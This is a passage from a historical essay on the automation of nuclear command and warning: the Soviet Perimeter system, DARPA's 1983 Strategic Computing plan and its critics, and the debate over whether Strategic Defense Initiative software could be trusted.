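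Podvig finds no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the alarm, though this carries limited weight because hardly any documents are available. He accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. An earlier false alarm gives his view some support. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran its computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. Data from a simulated Chinese attack reached the General Staff, much as test data would reach American command posts the following year. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact, and nobody began the launch procedure.

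The Soviet authorities took the 1983 alarm seriously. The defence minister had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer, and investigators questioned Petrov's conduct. He believed they wanted to blame him for the faults of a system that had gone into service too early.

### How Perimeter works

If a country waits for nuclear explosions before it retaliates, the first explosions may kill everyone authorized to give the order. The Soviet Union therefore built reserve command posts and several ways of sending launch orders to its missiles, including Perimeter.

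People have to switch Perimeter on. According to Podvig, they do this with the preliminary command, which needs the approval of the national leadership, probably the head of state, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, who confer on a secure line. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, described an arrangement that gives the military a larger role, in which the General Staff sends a "fail deadly" message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles.

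Once the system is on, its sensors monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. Beudot lists seismic, light and air-pressure data in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*. An earthquake causes no flash, so one type of data can be used to check another.

Perimeter also checks whether its lines to the General Staff work. If they do, and 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack, it shuts down, because officials who could order a strike are presumably alive. If the lines don't work, launch authority passes straight to the crew on duty in a protected bunker. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' wiki, gives this description, and The National Interest's *Dead Hand* gives part of it. The description probably comes from a 2009 Wired article by the journalist Nicholas Thompson.

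After a launch order, command rockets take off from hardened silos or mobile launchers. They carry radio transmitters and fly over the country for about half an hour, broadcasting the order to the surviving nuclear missiles. Missiles in silos then fire without any action by their crews.

The accounts disagree most about the crew in the bunker. Beudot describes three duty officers "with the fate of humanity in their hands". Blair describes a small team that performs "certain mechanical procedures" while the rest is automatic. Podvig thinks somebody would still have had to assess the situation, but he considers it unknown how free the crew really was to decide. He also objects that Blair conflates the launch itself with the decision to start it. If missiles leave their silos without local crews, the last step is automatic, but somebody at a command post may still have decided to start the sequence.

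Much of this information comes from Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces. Thompson spoke to him at length, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, and Podvig cites his book for the preliminary command and the conditions under which a reserve post could act. Their agreement on these points is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems. Blair interviewed unnamed Russian designers and operators, and wrote that American officials had corroborated key details.

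### The fully automatic version

Soviet planners considered at least two ways of taking the final decision away from people. In one, an early design for Perimeter, leaders would activate the system in advance, and the command rockets would launch unless a stop order arrived within a set time. The planners abandoned this design because they might have been unable to stop the process, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026), which summarises Podvig's book.

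The idea came up again in 1985, when Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained in an internal document that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had received too little attention. Leaders would have switched the system on during a crisis and notified the adversary. Podvig published the passage in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). The document is good evidence that no such system was in operation at the time, since Belyakov is unlikely to have asked for one that already existed.

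The equipment's capabilities are less clear. In 2006 Podvig wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response. In *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) he accepts that it was capable of working automatically in the 1980s. The two statements are consistent only if the hardware could have run without a human decision but the Soviet military never operated it that way.

### From the 1984 test to the present

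On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. According to Blair, the first was a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site. It relayed a launch order to the second, an SS-18, which flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. The tracking confirms the two flights, but Blair's explanation of their purpose comes from his interviews. Beudot dates Perimeter's entry into service to 1985, so it was not yet on duty on the night of Petrov's alarm.

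In September 2026 three news organisations reported on Object 1335, a command bunker inside Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) uses procurement records to show that the Russian military expanded the bunker between 2018 and 2024, with more than 600 kilometres of cable and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers. The investigators also relied on publications by two Russian officers. Colonel Andreyev wrote that the bunker went on combat duty in 2023, and Major General Khalin, who had worked on the upgrade, wrote that it had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

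Podvig agrees that the upgrade was large but rejects the word "reactivated", because nobody had deactivated the system. Earlier reports support him. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was keeping the system on combat alert and spending lavishly to modernise it, and Thompson told ABC News in 2009 that it was still in place, at a lower level of alert. The 2023 date may refer to the new equipment. Khalin described what the bunker can do, which does not show that Russia runs it without a human decision.

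### Restraint or danger

Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, two Russians whom Thompson interviewed, told him that the Soviet Union had built Perimeter to restrain its own leaders. A leader who sees signs of an attack may fear that he has to launch at once or lose the chance. If he trusts that retaliation will follow even if he dies, he can wait to see whether the warning is true. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Zheleznyakov as saying that the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads". Gizmodo Australia says this would explain the secrecy, because a system meant to frighten the Americans would have had to be public.

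The claim about motive rests on these two men. The reasoning fits what Podvig describes of Soviet procedure, in which leaders who received a warning could issue the preliminary command and put off the decision to launch. But it supports building a command system that survives an attack, and gives little support to removing the crew. A force that retaliates after riding out an attack doesn't need to act within seconds, so waiting for a human decision does it little harm. Full automation would prevent the crew from refusing to launch, which matters to a planner who doubts their resolve, but it would also prevent them from refusing a mistaken launch. The United States dealt with the same problem by relying on people. Blair reports that it gave some commanders advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions.

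The sunlight on clouds that caused the 1983 alarm could not have triggered Perimeter by itself. Even if the leaders had believed the alarm and issued the preliminary command, the sensors would have found no explosions. But an accidental launch or a terrorist's bomb in Moscow might set off the sensors and also cut the lines to the General Staff, so a single explosion could satisfy both checks. In peacetime the missing preliminary command would still prevent a launch. Under the 1985 proposal, leaders would have switched the system on during a crisis, removing that last safeguard. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to answer a single explosion because they could have taken it for an accident. A machine would follow the rule its designers had written for that case. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch could not be known, but was sure that it rose in a crisis.

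A crew in the bunker is only a partial safeguard. Podvig asks whether there is any difference between an operator turning a key when a red light comes on and the light's signal going straight to the lock. Soviet officers did not always obey such signals. According to Yarynich, a malfunction in the mid-1970s sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and officers at all but one recognised the mistake. But they were working in peacetime, and a crew that has lost contact with Moscow and whose instruments show nuclear explosions has few ways to discover that the alarm is false.

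Podvig worries more about the earlier stage, when officers assess the warning data and leaders decide on the preliminary command. Computers already do much of the assessment, and the people involved may simply accept the results. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has also allowed launch on warning. The warning satellites are "not in good shape", according to a December 2025 headline in the *Early warning* archive of Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. In *A Route to Armageddon*, Postol (2022) argues that poor satellite sensors and growing American firepower have forced Russia into a "doomsday posture". Podvig believes Russia probably still plans to wait for explosions before launching, in which case a false alarm from a failing satellite would be much less dangerous. The doctrine is compatible with either view, and Russia may have worded it to leave an attacker uncertain.

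## DARPA's Strategic Computing plan of 1983 and its critics

On 28 October 1983, a month after Stanislav Petrov reported his computer's alarm as false, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) proposed spending about $600 million over five years on computers that could reason about a battle. DARPA pays universities and companies for research that may become useful to the armed forces. *Strategic Computing* (1983) describes the technology it wanted and three military systems that would use it. DARPA thought that existing computers were too rigid for war and that more capable ones would solve the problem. Its critics agreed that existing computers were too rigid, but concluded that nobody should let computers make the most dangerous decisions.

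### The technology and its three applications

DARPA put much of its hope in expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, typically of the form "if this is so, then conclude that". The rules are separate from the rest of the program, so people can change them without rewriting everything, and the system can list the rules that led to a conclusion. By 1983 there were expert systems that diagnosed illnesses, interpreted measurements from oil wells and helped to maintain locomotives. DARPA wanted much larger ones, along with programs that could recognise objects, understand speech and read English. It planned faster chips and machines with many processors working at once to run them.

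It chose one application for each of three services:

| Application | Intended work | Estimated computing needs |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle (Army) | Plan a route of up to 50 km across country, drive it at up to 60 km/h, identify targets and report back | 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second (existing systems managed 50 to 100 a second) |
| Pilot's Associate (Air Force) | Monitor the aircraft, revise the mission plan, advise on tactics and respond to speech | Several thousand rules for the basic flight systems alone, applied about 100 times faster than was then possible |
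| Battle management system (Navy) | Estimate what the enemy intends, propose responses, simulate the results and write the orders | 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second |

Battle management is computing that tracks threats, assigns weapons to them and directs the fight. In DARPA's naval version, the system would propose plans and the commander would choose one. The pilot would also stay in charge, although the Pilot's Associate could take some prearranged actions. The land vehicle was meant for reconnaissance, but DARPA listed weapons delivery among the possible uses of such vehicles and imagined fully autonomous ones that could carry out attacks.

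DARPA also wanted each Pilot's Associate to share some of what it learned with the others automatically. Both useful and wrong lessons would then reach many aircraft quickly. Scharre's worry about a single software flaw in every weapon of a type would apply here too, and learning could introduce this flaw after testing had finished.

### The radar that lost four aircraft

DARPA illustrated the problem with an incident from an unnamed recent war. One side had a computer-controlled radar that was supposed to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre without being confused by decoys. The other side owned the same radar. Its pilots approached in groups of four and, as they came over the horizon, suddenly turned in four different directions. After such a turn, the average of the four positions is usually empty sky. The radar jittered around that average until it had lost all four tracks.

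This was a misinterpretation, because the radar worked as designed but its designers had not thought of this tactic. According to DARPA, the solution was logically simple, but the troops had no way to put it into the radar. Engineers at home had to recreate the situation, write and test new software, and have it flown to the radar sites, which took several days even as an emergency job.

DARPA took the incident as a reason to build better computers, though one could also read it as a warning against relying on them. The agency thought people could not manage without computers. Faster weapons with longer ranges had sped up battles, so armed forces were using more computers. War was also becoming less predictable, which limited the value of computers with fixed logic and forced commanders to rely on their staff, who were already receiving more information than they could absorb. DARPA hoped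 expert systems would overcome this problem because people could change the systems' rules quickly when the enemy did something new.

In the radar example, rules that soldiers could edit might have shortened the repair from days to hours, but somebody would still have had to notice the trick and understand it, probably after losing some aircraft. A hurried repair could also have caused a new fault. For example, a rule that split a track whenever the echoes separated might have kept the radar on the four aircraft but also made it track decoys. Part of the delay was for testing, which is how engineers discover such side effects.

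DARPA acknowledged that commanders were uneasy about what autonomous systems would do in the transition from peace to war, when the rules for opening fire can change quickly. Its most extreme example was defence against nuclear missiles, where reactions would have to be so fast that "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems". It added that the factors affecting decisions in such a defence would be very complex and unpredictable.

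### The reply from computer professionals

The best-known reply came from a new organisation, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, trace the group to a mailing list about nuclear war that researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center started in 1981. One founder, Severo Ornstein, had worked on SAGE, an early computerised air defence system. The group took its name in summer 1982 and registered as a non-profit early in 1983. It modelled itself on Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose members used their standing as doctors to oppose nuclear war.

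The members argued about whether to object to military computing on moral or technical grounds. Brian Smith, their first president, favoured technical arguments, particularly about the limits of computers. Such arguments suited an organisation of experts, but progress in computing could make them obsolete.

Ornstein, Smith and the researcher Lucy Suchman set out their objections in *The "Strategic Computing Plan"* (1985), which the magazine *Computers and People* reprinted from a professional journal. They had no quarrel with military projects as such and regarded artificial intelligence as an important technology. They objected to its use for critical decisions, and their argument has four premises:

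1. Faster weapons push armed forces to let machines decide, because people cannot keep up.
2. War is unpredictable, and its unpredictability is the gravest danger.
3. Any computer program, with or without AI, responds appropriately only within a limited range of situations.
4. False alarms of nuclear attack have not ended in disaster mainly because people with judgement and common sense had time to intervene.

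The critics concluded that automation would remove the human safeguard in the situations that programs handle worst, while giving politicians and the public a false sense of security. They did not claim that people could decide reliably at the speeds involved. They considered the danger a political problem that the technology DARPA offered as a solution had helped to create.

### How well the argument holds

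In missile defence, speed forces reliance on machines, as DARPA itself had written, but much of the plan concerned slower work. A reconnaissance vehicle can stop and wait for instructions, and a fleet's staff may have hours to compare plans. Ornstein and colleagues wrote that DARPA meant automatic systems to control strategic weapons, but the passage they quoted was about defence against missiles and did not describe any of the plan's three projects. Their claim that people had created the time pressure was better supported, since some of it comes from policies such as launch on warning.

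Nobody disputed that war is unpredictable, but some tasks are much more predictable than others. Physics largely determines the path of a falling rocket, so rules written in advance, like those of Israel's public warning service, can work well. DARPA wanted its naval system to estimate what an enemy fleet intends, which is a far more open-ended problem. The enemy can also make a predictable task less predictable, as the four pilots did by scattering.

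DARPA's own projects provided evidence that programs work well only in a limited range of conditions. A Good Science Project essay on the three applications reports that small changes in light, shadows and road conditions made the autonomous vehicle behave differently from one day to the next. One obstacle-avoidance program worked on the demonstration road but failed in a parking lot. In 1991 Captain Sheila Banks and Major Carl Lizza, who worked on the Pilot's Associate for the Air Force, wrote that the field lacked techniques for checking whether such systems were correct.

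Ornstein and colleagues attributed this limitation to a lack of common sense. Someone who gives a friend directions to their house doesn't mention fallen trees or flat tyres, because the friend will know what to do. People draw on this background knowledge without noticing it, and nobody can tell in advance which part they will need. The three authors thought this undermined any attempt to write common sense down, and said the expert systems of the day had less of it than a small child.

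That was a fair description in 1985, but it is no longer true of AI. Large language models get their background knowledge from vast amounts of text, so nobody has to write it down as rules. A current model can easily suggest what to do about a fallen tree or a flat tyre. Automatic translation, which the article cited as a promise AI had failed to keep, is now routine. A current model could also produce Petrov's argument about the five missiles, or flag that the missile counts of June 1980 made no sense.

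The more general claim, that every program has a limited range, still holds. Current systems have a much wider range, but its limits are harder to find. An engineer could read through an expert system's rules and discover that none of them covered aircraft that split up. Nobody can inspect a large neural network in that way, so engineers have to test it, and an enemy will look for situations that the tests left out. Even a machine with excellent common sense would need independent evidence. If its only input had been the data on NORAD's screens on 9 November 1979, it could have classified the false attack as real.

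People have indeed caught false alarms, although the article repeats the unproven story of the wrongly loaded tape. But the American officers who did so in 1979 and 1980 were working in peacetime and had minutes to compare their displays. Their success is a good argument for giving people time and separate sources of information, but it is weak evidence about decisions that must be made within seconds.

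Even if the four premises are true, they do not show that automation is worse than human control, because the authors thought people were unreliable at such speeds too. Automation may well be better for a ship's last defence, such as Phalanx. The argument is much stronger for decisions that could start a nuclear war, because a wrong launch would be catastrophic and a country can arrange its forces so that it does not have to decide quickly.

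The charge that the plan created false security is about politicians and officials rather than machines. As evidence, the critics quoted a 1984 Senate hearing at which DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, suggested that technology might keep a president from making a mistake. One hearing cannot show how widespread such confidence was, but Cooper was in charge of the programme.

### The defence of the programme

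Many computer scientists supported Strategic Computing, including some at the Xerox laboratory where its critics had first met. Mark Stefik's *Strategic computing at DARPA* (1985) called the programme ambitious and "basically sound", though with problems of definition and perhaps too tight a schedule. Finn and DuPont cite Stefik for the supporters' view that the programme could change computer science research for generations. That view is compatible with opposing the use of expert systems to control weapons.

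Jon Jacky, another critic, was unimpressed by such defences. In 1985 he wrote an article for *The Atlantic* about the software of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's proposed missile shield. He believes it was the first article in a popular publication to explain that software would be a serious problem. His chapter on Strategic Computing appeared in *Computers in Battle* (1987). In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a later guide to these writings, he says the chapter reports the "rationalizations, evasions, and misdirections" of the programme's apologists among computer scientists. He also objected that DARPA, once a generous sponsor of general research, had become "militant and politicized".

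The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on science, was more supportive of DARPA. Its *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) called it "absolutely right" to use three specific problems to drive the research and measure its progress, but the members could not agree on how soon any of the applications would work. The report compares a laboratory demonstration, which had 100 rules and a day to produce an answer, with a life-or-death application that would need 10,000 rules and an answer in one second. It also warns that obtaining the rules from human experts might cost more than everything else combined.

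Two members of the task force had deeper doubts. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for one of IBM's most important computers, thought the plan favoured "the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the doable". He feared that a generation of bright young scientists would waste their time on problems not ready to be solved. Robert Everett, who had helped to build SAGE, thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than faster computers. Their objections carry particular weight because neither man was hostile to military computing.

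Another defence is that the applications were included mainly to secure funding for research. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned but stopped funding before it was finished, gives the fullest account. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, conceived the programme as broad research into chips, computer designs and AI. He thought it futile to promise particular products, because nobody can schedule a breakthrough. Cooper believed that generals and members of Congress would pay only for something they could picture, so he insisted on including the three applications.

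Cooper also used fear of Japan, whose government had announced a large computing programme. Although he and Kahn had visited Japan and thought it was far behind, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later said. Congress approved the money in December 1983. Roland and Shiman report that computer scientists liked the funding but doubted the claims. At a conference in 1985, one participant said the programme was already a success because "We've got the money."

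If the applications were mostly a sales pitch, the critics were attacking machines that DARPA had no firm plan to put into service, and the danger was less immediate than they thought. But the critics would still have been partly right, because they had complained that AI researchers exaggerated to get funding and that politicians took the exaggerations literally, which is close to what the history describes. The applications were also more than a sales pitch, since Cooper used them to steer the research and DARPA paid contractors to build them. Roland and Shiman write that military officers saw the same walking war machines in the plan as the critics did, but liked the idea.

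AI researchers had their own reasons to worry about the programme's promises. AI Magazine (1985) printed a worst-case scenario in which the programme collapsed "as autonomous vehicles fail to roll", companies lost interest and nobody could get funding for anything connected with AI. It reported that some people called this the "AI Winter".

### What the three projects achieved

The naval project did best. DARPA's contractors installed a system near the Pacific Fleet's operational headquarters at Pearl Harbor and fed it the same data the headquarters received, but isolated it so that it could not affect real operations. Naval officers tested it and the developers corrected it. By 1987 it could do some work in 90 minutes that had previously taken 15 hours, and the Navy was using its first expert system to help monitor ships in the Pacific. A version for individual ships also proved useful in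 exercises, though it could not yet keep up with events in real time. Most of the Carnegie Mellon University researchers who worked on it had no security clearance, so they developed it with invented data and gave the Navy a new version twice a year.

The system succeeded, but the critics' argument applied least to the kind of work it did. It helped people make plans over hours, and they could check and reject its suggestions.

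The Pilot's Associate came closer to running at combat speed. In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated it in a simulated cockpit, where it dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. The computing for a 30-minute flight took 180 minutes, a delay the designers expected faster computers to eliminate. Conflicts among the system's several expert systems were harder to resolve. Each had its own objective, and they sometimes gave the pilot contradictory advice. Lockheed's engineers reduced these conflicts by adding a model of what the pilot was trying to achieve.

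The Air Force had hoped to have the system flying missions within about three years, but by around 1991 it clearly would not. Among other failings, the system could not recognise certain manoeuvres or predict accurately where the aircraft would be afterwards. DARPA, which funded the system, had opened its 1983 case for smarter machines with a similar problem, a radar that failed when faced with an unexpected manoeuvre.

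The autonomous vehicle made its first public run in May 1985. It followed a road for about 1,000 metres in about 1,000 seconds, a slow walking pace. It steered by its camera for roughly 85 per cent of the way and used a path stored in its memory when the camera's picture seemed unreliable. By the end of 1986 it could drive at 20 km/h on a 10-kilometre track with some obstacles. In the summer of 1987 it drove across open country on a route it had chosen itself, avoiding gullies, bushes and steep slopes.

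These demonstrations made the vehicle look more capable than it was. Its builder, the aerospace company Martin Marietta, spent months preparing for each one and had little time to try out new research. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, called the project "too much demo-driven". The Army had never asked for such a vehicle, and one officer complained that it was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

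Research on driving continued with Carnegie Mellon's own vehicle, NavLab. Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student there, trained a neural network to steer by showing it about 1,200 simulated pictures of roads, so nobody had to write rules for every kind of road. In 1995 a later system that combined this approach with an explicit model of the road drove 98 per cent of the way from Washington to San Diego. Learning from examples had greatly widened the range of roads the system could handle, but it still failed on sufficiently unfamiliar ones, such as new asphalt in Kansas at night without painted lines.

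### How the programme ended

Strategic Computing faded out over several years. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, describes goals that kept changing and quotes Roland and Shiman's count of at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme. After about 1990 the programme disappeared into a government initiative for supercomputers and networks, which had little to do with machine intelligence. Finn and DuPont put the total between 1983 and 1993 at $1 billion, up from the original $600 million.

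Later judgements of the programme differ. War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, says it promised too much, delivered too little and ended in "embarrassed obscurity". The Issues in Science and Technology reviewer considers it misleading to call the whole programme a failure. *ARPA and SCI*, another review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of the goals were premature. The plan's figures support this last view. DARPA estimated that the vehicle would eventually need a trillion computer operations a second to see well enough, while affordable machines could perform fewer than 100 million.

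Strategic Computing largely failed to produce weapons, and its best results were in research and planning aids. This partly vindicates Brooks and Everett, who had doubted that the applications were achievable. It did not settle the dispute with Ornstein, Smith and Suchman, because DARPA never put a machine in charge of the kind of decision they feared. DARPA had expected machines to decide almost alone in missile defence, but by the end of 1984 responsibility for missile defence had passed to the new Strategic Defense Initiative office.

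## Whether the software of the Strategic Defense Initiative could be trusted

In a televised speech on 23 March 1983, President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, aimed to build a shield that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight, partly with weapons in orbit. James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, led a feasibility study. According to the Reagan Library's *Summary and Conclusions of the Defensive Technologies Study* (2025), his team proposed research on sensors, directed-energy and conventional weapons, and battle management. An attack might involve thousands of warheads and many more decoys, far too many for a crew to assign weapons by hand, so the shield would depend on reliable software.

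### The first 300 seconds

The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), written for the Pentagon office that ran SDI, divides an intercontinental missile's flight into three phases. It puts the boost phase, when the engines burn, at "only several minutes". For the large missiles of the time, this meant roughly 180 to 300 seconds.

| Phase | Length in seconds | What the defence faces |
|---|---|---|
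| Boost | About 180 to 300 | One large, fragile missile with a bright exhaust |
| Midcourse | 1,200 to 1,800 | About ten warheads per missile, coasting through space among decoys |
| Terminal | As few as 40 | Warheads entering the atmosphere, which slows the lighter decoys |

A hit in the boost phase destroys about ten warheads and all their decoys, so the planners wanted weapons that could strike that early. But the boost phase is short. Suppose a missile burns for 300 seconds and the satellites need 60 of them to detect it and establish a track. An interceptor flying at 6 kilometres a second then takes 167 seconds to reach a missile 1,000 kilometres away, which leaves 73 seconds for a decision. If the missile burns for only 180 seconds, an interceptor launched as soon as the track is established still arrives 47 seconds too late. Eastport's members expected the Soviet Union to consider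 faster-burning rockets for this reason. Lasers would save the flight time, but each laser has to hold its beam on one missile before it can turn to the next, so any delay lets some missiles through.

Even Zbigniew Brzezinski's three to seven minutes for a decision to retaliate is long by comparison. At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in April 1984, which critics of DARPA's AI programme later quoted, Robert Cooper of DARPA and George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, conceded that a computer might therefore have to decide to fire. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president that he was out of the decision-making process, and Keyworth replied that he himself certainly had not. When Senator Joseph Biden asked about mistakes that might provoke a Soviet attack, Cooper suggested that technology might keep a president from making such a mistake. Biden answered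 that Cooper had convinced him that he did not want Cooper running the programme.

A missile defense that fired by mistake would do less harm than a nuclear missile force that did. The Eastport Study Group pointed out that none of the space-based weapons under study could damage anything on the ground, and thought a purely defensive force might need less human control than nuclear missiles do. But the weapons could have destroyed a Soviet rocket carrying cosmonauts, and Soviet commanders who saw American weapons firing over their territory might have thought a war was starting.

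The group still wanted people to authorise the release of weapons, and noted that commanders could arm only part of the system. But in a surprise attack, permission would have to arrive within about a minute. A president could also give it in advance during a crisis, but would have to decide based on the political situation, because there would be no missiles to assess yet. The computer alone would then determine whether an attack had begun.

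### Parnas's objections

David Parnas had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft and had no objection to defence research. He sat on the SDI computing panel that later produced the Eastport report, and he resigned on 28 June 1985. He submitted eight short essays with his resignation letter and then published them as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He avoided jargon so that non-programmers could follow them. He complained that every member of the panel stood to profit if the programme continued and that none had built real battle-management software, but he based his case against SDI on the nature of software.

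Most engineers can rely on small changes having small effects. A slightly heavier lorry bends a bridge slightly more, so engineers can learn a good deal about the loads in between by testing a few. In a program, one wrong character can change the result completely, as one wrong digit did in NORAD's messages of June 1980. Engineers also cannot test every case. A program with 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, combinations, and a computer testing a million of them a second would need about 40 million billion years. Computer chips have vast numbers of states too, but they consist largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test one at a time, whereas software has little of this repetition.

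Programmers work by trial and error. They write a program, test it, correct it and release it when the rate of new errors has fallen to a level managers accept. Users then find more errors. Parnas argued that this process would fail at every stage for SDI.

The designers would need to know what the program had to recognise before they wrote it. But the shield had to separate warheads from decoys when nobody knew for certain what either would look like, and an enemy could alter them on the day of the attack. It also had to work with whatever sensors, weapons and radio links survived an attack on the shield itself. Engineers can make programs that keep working when parts fail, but Parnas had seen this succeed only under four conditions, none of which would hold in a nuclear attack: people could predict the likely failures from experience, the failures were rare and independent, the system had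 spare capacity, and a late answer did no lasting harm.

The software of the Strategic Defense Initiative would be hard to test because nobody could stage a nuclear attack. For military aircraft, even a minor software change required tests on the ground and then flights that closely imitated battle, and errors still turned up in combat. Repairs in the field usually catch the errors that tests miss. The US Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and soldiers in Vietnam left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers. Such repairs would be impossible during an attack by intercontinental missiles, which would be over in about half an hour.

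Parnas then considered techniques that might have rescued the project. He had spent years working on the best available engineering methods. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked him to rewrite an existing program using these methods. They expected the job to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985. The methods reduced errors but did not eliminate them. They worked best for people who had built something similar before, and nobody had built anything like SDI. Parnas wrote that he could not build the SDI software even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect 20 years of research to change this.

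Parnas expected even less from artificial intelligence. The builders of expert systems added a rule whenever they found a case that the existing rules did not cover, which produced programs whose behaviour nobody could predict. Such systems also had to copy human experts, and Parnas doubted that any human could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. "Automatic programming", in which a computer writes the program from a description of the task, had always turned out to be a more convenient programming language. Even if a computer could write the program, it would need a trustworthy description of the task, which nobody could supply.

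The remaining option was mathematical proof. Because a program is a precise object, one can sometimes prove that it meets a specification, a formal statement of what it should do. The proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines that did neat mathematical tasks. Hardly any dealt with failing hardware, and he knew from pure mathematics that long proofs nobody but the writer has read often contain mistakes. He also asked what a proof would mean if the specification was wrong.

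These arguments give good reason to think that nobody could have been confident in the shield, but they do not show that it would have failed. Parnas's conclusion was about confidence, because he judged the project against Reagan's promise to make nuclear missiles obsolete. A country with that aim does need to be nearly certain that its defence works.

### What a proof shows

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), a talk for a physicians' congress on accidental nuclear war, deals mainly with Parnas's question about specifications. Smith, who had joined Ornstein and Suchman in criticising DARPA's plan, accepted that proofs were useful and would improve, but thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" for computer scientists to call them proofs of correctness.

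He gave the example of a program that, given a number C, should produce numbers A and B whose product is C. A programmer writes the program, proves that it meets this specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the programmer forgot to exclude 1 in the specification. After the programmer corrects this, the program may return −1 and −14, which also meet the new specification.

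The programmer in this example can see at once that the answer is wrong, but an omission is harder to notice when the specification concerns the physical world. Every program works from a model that leaves out most of the world. Traffic lights, for instance, may respond to the metal in cars but fail to detect a bicycle. A proof establishes that the program agrees with the specification, but both describe the same model, so the proof does not show that the model fits the world. Smith said there was no theory at all of how models fit the world.

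Smith's main example was the alarm that the rising moon set off at the Greenland radar in October 1960. According to press reports he cites, officers doubted the warning because the system was new, tension was fairly low and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. An attempt to override the system failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea cable. The designers had left the moon out of their model and would have left it out of the specification too, so the program would have been proved correct and still raised the alarm.

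Simulations have the same weakness. A simulated attack contains only the decoys its programmers thought of, so it tests the software against their model. Like Borning, Smith concluded that programs become trustworthy mainly through long use in real conditions, and he hoped that a missile shield would never be used in those conditions. He did not think people could do much better at such speed, since they reason from partial models too. He suggested negotiating treaties that would slow the weapons down.

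### Looser designs and lower aims

After Parnas left, the rest of the panel agreed with much of his argument. The Eastport Study Group wrote that software of this size would inevitably contain errors, that only a war could fully test the shield, and that neither AI nor proofs would be enough on their own. But it concluded that the necessary software was within reach if the designers of the whole system simplified what the software had to do.

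The Eastport group criticised SDI's contractors for working out the sensors and weapons first and treating battle management as something to add at the end, for less than 5 per cent of the cost. The contractors' designs gathered information about every target into a single picture, which made the software complicated and let one error affect everything. The Eastport group proposed small "battle groups" of neighbouring satellites that would mostly act by themselves. Each battle group would need detailed, rapid information only about missiles within its reach, and could send a summary to higher commanders every second or so.

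Independent groups would waste some ammunition, because two of them might shoot at the same missile. In the panel's preliminary simulations, satellites that chose their targets independently needed only about 20 per cent more shots than perfectly coordinated ones. But the groups' independence would let engineers test one group and infer how the others would perform. The panel compared this with the way planners assess offensive missiles. If a type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 per cent of those missiles to work in a war, because one missile's failure doesn't normally cause another's.

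Decentralisation would have made the programs simpler and stopped local faults from spreading. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* likewise argued that many small computers would be less vulnerable to catastrophic failure than one large one. But the reliability of the whole shield can be inferred from that of one group only if the groups fail independently. If 100 groups each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that 30 or more fail is less than one in ten million. If the 10 per cent is instead the chance that every group relies on the same wrong assumption about Soviet decoys, the whole shield has a 10 per cent chance of failing.

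The panel suggested buying the groups from different suppliers so that they would not share errors. This helps with programming mistakes, but much less with a mistaken belief about the decoys, because the suppliers would all depend on the same American intelligence. The comparison with offensive missiles also fails here, since a missile silo does not change its appearance to deceive the warhead. The panel admitted that some coordination had to remain, such as deciding which warheads to attack in midcourse so that no area faced too many at the end. Engineers would have to test this coordination in simulations.

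Other defenders said that the shield did not need to be so reliable. JMC (1985), a draft note in the files of John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence," disputes the claim that SDI's programs could not work even in principle. It recommends simulated environments and mathematical verification, and adds, "Perfection is not required in order to have a deterrent effect."

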